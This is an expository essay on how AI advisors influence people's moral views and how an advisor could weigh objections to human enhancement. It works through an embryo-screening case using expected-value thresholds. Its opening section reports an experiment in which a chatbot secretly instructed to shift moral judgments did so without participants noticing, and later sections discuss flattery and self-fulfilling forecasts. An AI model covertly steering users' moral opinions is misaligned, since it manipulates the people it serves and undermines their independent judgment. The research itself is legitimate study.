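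Teng and colleagues found that a chatbot could make people's moral judgments more lenient or stricter, and that the changes were still present two weeks later. In Hong Kong, 53 young people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discussed some of them with a chatbot that had been secretly instructed to change their minds. It argued for leniency on acts the person had rated above five and for strictness on acts rated below five. Ratings of the acts it defended fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of the acts it condemned rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, though only 26 people had rated any act low enough to be included in this group.

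The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and chance could produce the same pattern, because people who give an unusually high rating one day tend to give a more ordinary one the next. The comparison conversations can't rule this out, since they were about acts whose average ratings were already near the middle, but the researchers report that further checks ruled it out.

Participants found the persuading chatbot no more convincing than one that kept to non-moral subjects. They apparently did not notice its influence, although nobody asked them directly whether it was trying to change their minds. The chatbot that kept to non-moral subjects produced no change in moral ratings, so talking to a machine isn't enough to change them. But it avoided the moral arguments, so we can't infer that a balanced account of them would also leave people's views unchanged.

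An AI's moral answers seem to influence people more when it gives reasons. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports an experiment in which 165 people faced moral dilemmas after seeing answers that went against accepted norms. An AI that explained its answers influenced them about as much as a human majority did.

An ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to persuade people, so one conversation with it probably has a smaller effect than these experiments suggest. People who change their opinions may not change their behaviour either. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that neither kind of advice changed what people did when rewards depended on their choices. This matters less for public opinion, since a person can answer a poll or vote for a ban without giving anything up.

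### Distrust as a defence

Many people say they distrust moral advice from machines, which might protect them from this influence. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies by the psychologists Simon Myers and Jim Everett, with 2,604 participants in total. Participants trusted AI moral advisors less than human ones, even when both gave the same advice. They especially distrusted advisors, human or AI, who would harm a few people to help many, or who put many strangers before family and friends. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with the AI more often in future than with a human.

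Distrust seems to be a weak defence, though. People say they least trust moral advice that favours the greatest overall good, but the chatbot that gave such advice changed the views of Lyu and colleagues' participants about as much as the rule-based chatbot did, and its effect lasted slightly better. A buyer can distrust an estate agent and still be persuaded by what the agent points out about a house. Distrust may do more to stop people asking an AI for moral advice, but someone who asks about the price of embryo screening may get moral advice as well.

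### A model of users and their assistants

An experiment that lasts a few weeks can't show what happens over decades. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), explores this with a mathematical model. The model has three main parts: the user's values, the assistant's estimate of those values, and the user's surroundings, which stand for whatever values would currently serve the user best. The full model describes values with 60 numbers, but one, such as how far a person accepts enhancement, is enough to see how it works.

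At each step, the assistant closes a fraction *l* of the gap between its picture of the user's values and the user's real values. The user moves a fraction *w* of the way towards the surroundings by learning from experience, and a fraction *a* of the way towards the assistant's picture. Because that picture is always a little out of date, the assistant pulls the user back towards what they used to think.

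Suppose the surroundings change at a steady speed *v*. The user and the assistant eventually change at the same speed, each some distance behind. The assistant trails the user by *v*/*l*, because closing a fraction *l* of that gap moves it by exactly *v*. The user moves forward by *w* times their own lag and back by *a* times *v*/*l*, and the difference must also equal *v*:

*w* × lag − *a* × *v*/*l* = *v*

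lag = (*a* + *l*) / (*l* × *w*) × *v*

The number multiplying *v* is how many steps the user is behind. The table gives it for *w* = 0.05. The last column, calculated from the same equations, shows how long a user takes to adjust to a single sudden change in the surroundings.

| Assistant's influence (*a*) | Steps behind, slow-learning assistant (*l* = 0.1) | Steps behind, fast-learning assistant (*l* = 0.5) | Steps to close half of a sudden gap (*l* = 0.1) |
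| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 24 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 36 | 66 |

With these equations, an assistant delays moral change but doesn't stop it. Even at the strongest influence in the table, users change as fast as their surroundings, only later, and they catch up if the surroundings stay still. Whether an extra 80 steps matters depends on how long a step is, which the researchers don't specify. If a step is a day, the delay is less than three months, and if it is a month, the delay is almost seven years. The researchers also chose the values of *a*, *l* and *w* without measuring them in real people.

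The delay becomes more serious when the surroundings depend on what people think, as laws and customs do. Tomašev and colleagues model this by moving the surroundings a fraction *k* of the way towards the population's average values at each step. The assistants slow changes in users' values, which in turn slows changes in their institutions. Everything then changes at the outside speed divided by 1 + (*k*/*w*)(1 + *a*/*l*). If *k* is 0.05 and *l* is 0.1, norms change at half the outside speed without AI influence, but at a sixth of it when *a* is 0.4.

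Users would have little reason to notice. The researchers assume that people rely less on an assistant that misjudges their values, but the gap between user and assistant is *v*/*l* no matter how strongly the assistant influences the user. People would keep using the assistant more than 99% of the time at the default settings if their surroundings change steadily. Flattery would make the gap even harder to see.

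### When the developer has values too

An assistant that learned only from its user could entrench that user's old objections, but it would have no view of its own about enhancement. Real assistants also get values from their developers. In an extension of the model, the assistant's picture moves a fraction *c* of the way towards a fixed set of developer values at each step. This pulls the user towards those values with strength *a* × *c*/(*l* + *c*), and the pull does not weaken over time.

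Suppose two towns have no contact with each other. Conditions in one favour embryo editing (scored +1), and conditions in the other count against it (−1). Without AI, the residents' opinions settle at +1 and −1. Suppose everyone then gets an assistant whose developer's values are at 0, with *l* and *c* both 0.1 and *w* still 0.05. If *a* is 0.1, the towns settle at +0.5 and −0.5. If *a* is 0.4, they settle at +0.2 and −0.2, and most of the disagreement has gone, though nobody in either town has learned anything new about editing.

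If the developer's values are at +1 and *a* is 0.4, the town that had reason to oppose editing ends up at +0.6, in favour of it. An observer who knew only the poll results might conclude that the town's objections had been prejudices that faded with time.

The example probably exaggerates the effect of a neutral assistant, because the equations treat neutrality as a pull towards the middle. An assistant that explained both sides well might leave people's opinions unchanged, or give each side better reasons for what it already thought. But a developer can't avoid the problem by declaring its assistant neutral, since the assistant still has to choose which objections to mention.

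### Falling behind a bad change

Tomašev and colleagues count users as successful when their values fit their surroundings, so the equations can't be used to judge whether growing acceptance of enhancement would be progress. Suppose an American in 1937 had owned an assistant that kept her close to the views of 1900, before any state had a sterilisation law. She would have disagreed sharply with the majority who supported forced sterilisation, and this would have counted as a failure in the model. The researchers acknowledge the problem and say that keeping older values may protect people against some harmful changes, such as the erosion of human rights.

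This also affects the researchers' proposed remedy, which is for the assistant to reduce its influence and learn faster when the user falls out of step with their surroundings. The assistant would have to identify what those surroundings now require, and the researchers accept that in practice it would have to rely on indirect signs. It might treat a fashion as a requirement, or help people adapt to something they would do better to resist. If acceptance of embryo editing were growing only because people were getting used to it, such an assistant would stop holding them back just when their old objection was most useful.

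Another drawback of fast learning is that an assistant that comes to match its user's opinions may make the user more confident in them, since people often become more confident when someone agrees with them. The DeepMind model leaves out this effect because it has no measure of confidence. In its equations, an assistant that matches its user perfectly has no influence, because their opinions don't differ.

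### Hearing our own opinions back

A different model, in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), does include confidence. In it, a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each has some evidence and tells an AI what they think. The AI combines the answers and reports the result to everyone. People treat this result as new evidence, although it partly consists of their own opinions. They therefore count those opinions twice, grow more confident and tell the AI so, and the process repeats.

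The process runs away if the number of users, multiplied by the AI's trust in each user and by each user's trust in the AI, exceeds 1. With 100 users, this happens if each side gives the other's reports only a little more than a tenth of the weight it gives its own. The group is then practically certain to settle on a wrong answer, but the theorem doesn't establish how wrong, and even a tiny error would count. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer and that people have independent evidence about it, which some philosophers would deny in the case of repugnance.

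Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people who kept consulting an AI authority about four disputed topics, such as whether population decline is good for the young. On every topic, opinion converged near one extreme. The same small language model played all 100 people and the authority, so the agreement may partly reflect that model's tendencies.

Their evidence from real users is mixed. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages across more than 800,000 ChatGPT conversations. The trend in variety turned downwards after each of three model updates, which is what they expected if new versions were feeding users' ideas back to them. Over the whole period, though, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. Variety of ideas is also different from disagreement, since a thousand people can all ask about abortion and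 hold opposite views. The researchers call the evidence early-stage and suggest that AI companies, which are well placed to run randomised trials, do so.

### Training AI on nine centuries of moral change

Tomašev and colleagues note that an assistant that learns only from someone's past preferences gives no weight to their future selves. Pettigrew's weighted average would count those selves, but this requires some idea of what people will value later. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to train AI systems to follow or predict moral change. They feared that systems trained on today's preferences would entrench today's moral mistakes.

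The researchers collected texts from 1221 to 2022, almost all in English. They further trained a small and a large version of Meta's Llama 3 model on each century's writing, producing 18 models to stand in for people of the past. They used a questionnaire to score each model on 19 dimensions of morality and worldview. They then set three tasks that used the small models and scored the results by how closely the values matched.

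| Task | Aim | Best score | Perfect score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow | Match the values of the current century as it changes | 7.0 | 8 |
| Predict | Match the values of later centuries | 31.7 | 45 |
| Coevolve | Learn from simulated people while influencing them, and bring them closer to later values | 39.0 | 45 |

Retraining the AI on each century's values in turn, without making any predictions, earned the best score for prediction. Methods that extended past trends did slightly worse. They outperformed plain retraining when the researchers used a different training technique, but still did not beat the best overall score. The researchers describe these results as exploratory.

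High scores were also fairly easy to get, because the models standing in for different centuries gave similar answers to many of the moral questions. They may not have been very good stand-ins. When asked about God and the king, the thirteenth-century model answered that "in many monarchies" people often consider the king to be appointed by God. That sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than a medieval subject, as we might expect from a modern model with some old books added.

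The researchers point out a deeper limitation of extending trends. Moral change often depends on new concepts, which a trend in old answers can't produce. For example, someone who charted how far patients obeyed their doctors between 1300 and 1800 could have predicted a little more or less obedience, but would have been very unlikely to think of informed consent.

Later work has had mixed success. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) trained five open models on successive rounds of a values survey in China and the United States, and reports that this improved their predictions of the next round. But that round was already over by the time of the test, so the models could have learned about it from other text. Strimling and colleagues ran a stricter test by publishing their forecasts before a survey came out. According to *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026), language models represent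 differences between countries well but are unreliable about how a country's values have changed. An advisor's confident forecast about embryo editing in 2060 therefore deserves some suspicion.

Models of past opinion may be more useful for understanding the past. In *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), people talked either to a modern AI or to one limited to what was known in 1930. Those who talked to the 1930 version came to think worse of people a century ago, and so saw less moral decline since. This is another case of an AI changing moral opinion, although the AI discussed history and made no forecast.

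### Forecasts that make themselves true

*ProgressGym* measures progress by how closely the values of an AI, or of the people it influences, match those of later centuries. The paper says it makes no assumptions about the direction of moral progress, but this score assumes that later values are better. An AI that anticipated the popularity of eugenics, as Galton did, would have earned credit for it.

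Predicting moral change is therefore different from justifying it. A forecast describes what people will believe, but whether they will be right depends on their reasons. The difference is smaller if the forecast is about what people would think after learning more and reasoning well. But to make that forecast, an advisor would have to identify the facts and arguments that would persuade them, and it could simply present those. *ProgressGym* proposes something similar, using AI to help with moral philosophy, which might also supply the new concepts that trends can't.

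A widely used advisor's forecasts can also change the opinions they predict. Suppose 60% of people object to embryo editing and would go on objecting if left alone. An AI advisor wrongly predicts that this will fall to 40% within ten years, and so plays down the objection. If 4% of the remaining objectors drop the objection each year because of the advice, about 40% of people will still object after ten years (60 × 0.96¹⁰ = 39.9), and the forecast will look accurate. Going by Kay and colleagues' findings, just telling people the forecast could have some of this effect.

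An advisor that predicted objections would last, and so kept repeating them, could likewise make its forecast come true. Polls alone would not reveal the mistake in either case. A developer could look for it by leaving the forecast out of a random sample of users' conversations and checking whether the objection faded as fast among those users. The comparison would probably understate the advisor's influence, because people in the two groups would talk to each other.

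## Weighing an objection in a particular request

A couple asking about choosing an embryo can't wait until 2060 to see what people think then. They need to know how much weight to give today's objections in their decision. An AI advisor could defer to the objections most people hold, discount those that look like bias, list them without comment, or test each one and tell the couple what it found.

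### Four policies

Deferring to public opinion is simple, and it is hard to talk an advisor out of it with a clever argument. But it makes the advice depend on the polls. A deferential advisor would have turned couples away from IVF in 1969 and raised few objections to forced sterilisation in 1937. It would have raised none with parents who asked about oestrogen for a tall daughter.

Discounting biased objections seems more discerning. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, want AI to help people make moral judgments free of ignorance, confusion and bias, and use the allocation of donated kidneys as a test case. Discounting them works fairly well where people agree about what counts as a bias, but people often disagree about this when judging enhancement, as the dispute over status quo bias shows. An objection can also come from bias and still be sound.

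An advisor that only lists objections avoids these mistakes, and Anthropic's default for Claude on contested moral questions is close to this policy. But a bare list gives a false claim as much space as a true one, and the advisor still has to choose what to include. O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022) suggest in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* that an assistant could build arguments for and against each option from the user's existing values. A utilitarian considering giving up meat would get utilitarian arguments. Under this approach, a couple who had never thought about accepting children as they come would probably not hear Sandel's objection.

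Testing each objection takes the most work, and the advisor's own leanings can distort the tests. It still seems the best of the four approaches, provided the advisor explains its reasoning, because the user can then see where the advisor made a judgment and disagree with it.

### Advisors built on the user's own values

Philosophers were designing moral advisors before chatbots made them practical. *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes one such design. The user tells the software which moral principles matter to her, or it infers them from her answers about cases. It then gathers the relevant facts and ranks her options by how well they fit those principles. Moral experts would add basic filters so that it never advised anyone to kill or steal. A Catholic could choose a version set up by Catholic experts.

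An objection then has weight only if the user shares it or the filters include it. The Catholic version would presumably treat the destruction of embryos as decisive, and a utilitarian's version might barely mention it. This approach is reasonable when an adult is deciding about her own body, but less so when parents are choosing for a child, who has had no chance to enter any values.

Giubilini and Savulescu regard disgust as a useful but unreliable alarm. They expect their advisor to warn the user better, by pointing out features of a situation that matter by the user's own standards. But the advisor can only check for features that someone has already described. If Kass is right about repugnance, disgust is most useful when nobody can yet say what is wrong.

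They also claim that critics of enhancement object mainly to biomedical means and not to the results. Sandel also condemns parents who drill a child at the piano, so an advisor that relied on this summary would misreport his view.

*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) asks what such an advisor should do if the user's principles are themselves unacceptable. Filters are a partial answer, but Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) show in *Artificial Moral Advisors* that they can be awkward. Even a ban on racial discrimination becomes controversial when a user wants to favour shops owned by members of minorities.

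Their main criticism is that people's values change. Moral judgments shift with the wording of a question, with recent experience and with events such as the murder of George Floyd, so an advisor that relies on stored values may give outdated advice. A couple who described their values before fertility treatment may feel differently after three failed cycles. Liu and colleagues add that a person is never free of such influences, so she can never enter her true values. If so, asking again each time won't fully solve the problem. An advisor can at least ask in more than one way and rely more on the answers that stay the same.

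### Advisors that ask questions

In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) distinguish two kinds of moral advisor. An authority machine tells the user what to do. An inspiration machine gets her to see the reasons for herself, which they think is the only way an advisor can make her a better moral agent. In their example, Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, or he can point at the window and let her look. A woman who skips embryo screening because her advisor told her to has learned nothing that would help her decide about a memory drug.

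Landes and colleagues think an advisor built on the user's own values would tend to become an authority machine. People rate their own values highly, so they would trust advice that seemed to follow from them, and they might feel that their moral work was done once they had set the system up. Landes and colleagues prefer the Socratic assistant that Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed in 2020, which starts with no values and asks the user why she thinks something, what she means by a word, and whether she has noticed that two of her claims conflict. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) argues that AI must strengthen people's ability to decide for themselves to improve them morally more than human teaching does.

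People going through IVF are often distressed, and repeated "why?" questions could feel like an interrogation. *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026) compared several personas for a moral assistant and found that the Socratic one was good at reasoning but poor at responding to emotion. The paper recommends using the Socratic persona only when someone asks to explore their values, and dropping it at once if the user may be in danger.

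Questions also can't supply facts, such as how accurately a genetic score predicts intelligence. It's fine for a couple to take an expert's word about that, as we do about most of science. So an advisor can reasonably speak with authority about the test and leave the couple to judge how much they value accepting a child as it comes. Landes and colleagues allow for this, since an inspiration machine may make assertions as long as the user treats them as something to think about.

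### How small a chance is enough

After all the questions, the couple may still not know whether an objection is sound. This is moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral claims are true rather than about facts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue in *Moral Uncertainty* that it is a mistake to simply act on the moral view one finds most likely.

One problem is that the result depends on how people count views. For example, a woman who gives a 40% chance to a view that forbids screening and 60% to one that permits it will screen. If she then notices that the permissive view comes in two slightly different versions, each with a 30% chance, the view that forbids screening becomes her favourite, though nothing about screening has changed.

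More fundamentally, acting on the most likely view ignores what is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Julia, who is late for work and could speed round a blind corner. Probably nobody is crossing the road, but she still shouldn't speed, because hitting someone would be far worse than being late. They think we should treat moral risks the same way, by weighting the strength of each view's reasons by the chance that the view is true.

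For a single objection the arithmetic is short. Suppose going ahead with an enhancement gains *B* if the objection is unsound and loses *H* if it is sound, while declining gains and loses nothing. If *q* is the chance that the objection is sound, the expected result of going ahead is

(1 − *q*) × *B* − *q* × *H*

This is above zero only if *q* is less than *B* / (*B* + *H*). With *B* = 1 and *H* = 9, the threshold is 10%.

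Suppose the advisor is 85% sure that the objection is mere bias. That leaves a 15% chance that it is sound, and the expected result is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 9 = −0.5. Because the result is negative, the objection prevails even though it is probably worthless. A critic who wants to dismiss it has to show either that it has less than a 10% chance of being sound or that less is at stake.

This may seem to let objectors win any argument by claiming that the stakes are enormous. If *H* were a million times *B*, a chance of about one in a million would be enough. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a similar worry about Peter Singer's argument that failing to give to the very poor is as wrong as letting a child drown in front of you. They estimate that the stakes are at least ten times as high if Singer is right as if he is wrong, but perhaps less than a hundred times as high. Someone who gives Singer's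 view a 10% chance should therefore donate, and someone who gives it less than 1% need not. They conclude that people have to argue about both the chances and the stakes.

The formula also assumes that declining is morally neutral. Savulescu has argued elsewhere that parents have a moral reason to select the child who can expect the best life. Anyone who thinks he may be right has to count the possibility that declining is also wrong.

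### Waiting to find out

People who are unsure can sometimes wait and learn more. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the value of doing so with Jonny, an ice-cream seller who can rent a stall for $10. Sun and rain are equally likely, and he will take in $50 if it is sunny and nothing if it rains. Renting the stall would make him $15 on average after rent. With a perfect forecast, he would rent only on sunny days and make $20 on average, so he should pay up to $5 for the forecast.

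They apply the same method to moral information, by which they mean any argument, experience or intuition that should change a person's moral beliefs. With the earlier stakes of a gain of 1 or a loss of 9, a woman who thinks there is a 5% chance that the objection is sound would go ahead, with an expected result of 0.5. If she could learn the truth first, she would go ahead only if the objection was unsound, which would raise her expected result to 0.95, so learning the truth is worth 0.45 to her.

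She is unlikely to learn it for certain. If waiting a year had a 20% chance of settling the question, the wait would be worth only 0.09, and she should wait only if the year of benefit she would lose is worth less than that. A woman who put the chance at 15% would decline for now anyway, so she loses nothing by keeping the question open.

Information is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. Someone who would refuse a memory drug whatever the trials showed has no reason to wait for the results. Waiting for public opinion to shift is also a poor use of time, unless people are changing their minds because they have learned something.

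### Putting two moral views on one scale

*H* is the hardest number to find because it measures how bad going ahead would be according to a view the user may not hold. MacAskill and colleagues use animals to illustrate the difficulty. Someone who comes to believe that animals matter as much as people could now think that animals matter far more than she had thought, or that people matter far less. Eating chicken is a grave wrong in the first case and a small one in the second.

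Sandel's objection raises the same problem. Suppose a couple now value a small gain in intelligence at 10 and accepting a child as it comes at 1. If Sandel is right, acceptance is worth more than the gain, say ten times as much. The couple could correct their values in either of two ways.

| View | Accepting the child as it comes | Gain in intelligence | Net result of choosing by score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
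| The couple's present view | 1 | 10 | +9 |
| Sandel is right, and they underrated acceptance | 100 | 10 | −90 |
| Sandel is right, and they overrated intelligence | 1 | 0.1 | −0.9 |

If they underrated acceptance, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 90), or about 9%. If they overrated intelligence, it is 9 / (9 + 0.9), or about 91%. An objection with the same chance of being sound could therefore be decisive or almost irrelevant, depending on which mistake they made.

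MacAskill and colleagues think a person can reasonably give some credence to either comparison, so no advisor can work out the correct one for her, but it can ask. Most couples could answer the question "If Sandel is right, have you been missing something precious, or making a fuss about something trivial?"

### A couple with five embryos

An American couple who have five healthy frozen embryos and want one child might ask an AI advisor whether to pay for a test that ranks the embryos by predicted intelligence. At $2,500 an embryo, the price of one company D'Agostino describes, testing all five would cost $12,500. British clinics are not allowed to choose embryos this way, but in December 2025 the Guardian reported that some British patients were obtaining their embryos' genetic data and sending it to an American company.

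The benefit depends on how much of the variation in intelligence the score explains. Brothers and sisters share many genes, so the variance of scores among one couple's embryos is only about half that in the population. If the score explains a share *v* of the variance in IQ, its standard deviation among the embryos is 15 × √(*v*/2) points. The highest-scoring of five embryos is on average 1.16 standard deviations above their mean. But an embryo often fails to become a baby, and the couple then have to use the one with the next-highest score.

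| Share of IQ differences the score explains | Average gain if the top embryo always becomes a child | Average gain if half of transfers succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 2.8 points | 1.6 points |
| 10% | 3.9 points | 2.2 points |
| 15% | 4.8 points | 2.7 points |

In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated the gain at about 2.5 points, without allowing for failed transfers. The Guardian reported in 2024 that one company was telling customers to expect over six points from the best of ten embryos, which would require a score that explained about 14% of the differences. The advisor should ask whether the company tested its score on siblings. Scores usually predict better among unrelated people than among siblings, partly because they also pick up the effects of growing up in an educated family, and all five embryos would grow up in the same family. Most scores are also less accurate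 for people without European ancestry.

Even an honestly reported score leaves a lot to chance. If a score explains 5% of the variation in intelligence, the top-scoring of five embryos would grow into a cleverer person than one picked at random from the other four about 59% of the time. Choosing by score may also have side effects. In 2021 Patrick Turley and colleagues warned that some genetic variants linked to more years of education are also linked to bipolar disorder.

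The couple can expect mixed reactions, since far fewer Americans approve of screening for traits than for disease. But Meyer and colleagues found that 38% would probably use screening to improve a child's chance of attending a top college, if it were free and safe.

The advisor can then ask the same questions about each objection. Does it apply to this choice? Are its factual claims true? Would it hold up under the reversal test, or if the default were different? How likely is it to be sound, and how much would be lost if it were? The objection to destroying embryos, for example, applies only in part to this couple's choice. They will have embryos left over whichever one they choose, so the objection gives them a reason not to create more for the sake of a better ranking, but little reason to choose at random among the five.

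One objection is that screening is unfair. It applies here, since most people can't afford to spend $12,500 to have a slightly more intelligent child. The reversal test does little to weaken it, because someone can object to buying an advantage without thinking it would be fairer to choose the embryo with the lowest score. Asking whether the couple would pay for a private tutor is more useful. If they would, they should either explain how screening differs or reconsider the tutor.

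The stakes can be estimated from the worst case, in which a poorer child loses a point for every point the couple's child gains. If the couple count a poorer child's loss double, a gain of 1.6 points does 3.2 points' worth of harm. The net harm, *H*, is then 1.6, the same as the benefit, *B*, so the threshold is 50%. Intelligence is useful for much more than beating other people, so the worst case is less likely than that, perhaps 25%, and unfairness alone shouldn't stop them.

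MacAskill and colleagues would add that the money has other uses. They cite a 2016 estimate that giving $3,200 to a malaria charity does about as much good as saving a young child's life. By that estimate, donating the price of the test would do about as much good as saving nearly four children. This is a serious point, but it applies equally to optional purchases unrelated to enhancement, such as a new kitchen.

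**Sandel's objection to choosing a child's talents** clearly applies. IVF already involves some choosing, since embryologists grade embryos by appearance and transfer the most promising, but Sandel could reply that they do this to achieve a pregnancy, not to get a particular kind of child. Nobody has yet followed parents who used such a score to see whether they became less accepting. The reversal test doesn't answer the objection, because Sandel would object just as much to choosing the lowest score.

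Changing the default is more revealing. Suppose the clinic automatically ranked all embryos by intelligence, and the couple had to ask for a random choice. If they would ask, their objection goes beyond attachment to the usual procedure. If they wouldn't, the objection may not matter much to them.

To find the stakes, the advisor can ask the parents how many IQ points their child would have to gain to make up for the loss if Sandel were right. Suppose they say ten. *B* is the expected gain of 1.6 points and *H* is 10 − 1.6 = 8.4, so the threshold is 16%.

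The two objections also add up. A 25% chance of 3.2 points' worth of unfairness takes 0.8 points off the expected benefit, which halves it. The couple should then go ahead only if they think Sandel has less than an 8% chance of being right. A score that explained three times as much would raise that threshold to only about 14%.

The advisor should not estimate the chance that Sandel is right, since nobody has a record of being right about such questions. It should tell the couple that the test would probably gain their child less than two points, that committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine consider such screening unproven, and that unfairness is a real but modest reason against it. It should add that even a small chance that Sandel is right would be enough to decide against the test, but that this depends heavily on their answer of ten. If they had said two, the threshold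 would be 40%. It could also say that $12,500 is a lot to pay for so little, whatever they think of Sandel.

Waiting for a better test would not help them much. The embryos would remain usable, but going from the worst score in the table to the best adds only about one point, which is a small gain for several years without a child. A better test also would not settle whether Sandel is right.

### An adult with a pill, and a ministry with a bill

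For an adult considering a drug that she can stop taking, the possible loss is much smaller. If *H* falls from 9 to 1 while *B* stays at 1, the threshold rises from 10% to 50%, and an objection with a 15% chance of being sound no longer prevails. She can also test the drug by taking it for a month and then stopping, particularly if she asks a friend to judge the results. An advisor built on her own values suits this case best. It should still check that the drug is reversible, because some drugs are hard to give up.

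A ministry writing a law on embryo scores has to give unfairness much more weight than a couple choosing an embryo does. One couple's choice barely affects anyone else's chances, but a law could let much of the richest tenth of the population choose in every generation. The ministry also can't ask a single family what openness to the unbidden is worth, so an advisor should show it how the threshold changes under several answers. The advisor should separately report how many citizens object, because citizens are entitled to a say in the law even if their objection is weak.

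A legislature can lower the stakes in ways that parents can't. It could license a few clinics, require them to follow the children, and have the permission expire after ten years unless renewed, though expiry would not undo the choices parents had already made. It could also forbid companies to advertise a score until they had shown that it works on siblings. Even someone who rejects every moral objection to screening has reason to support that rule.
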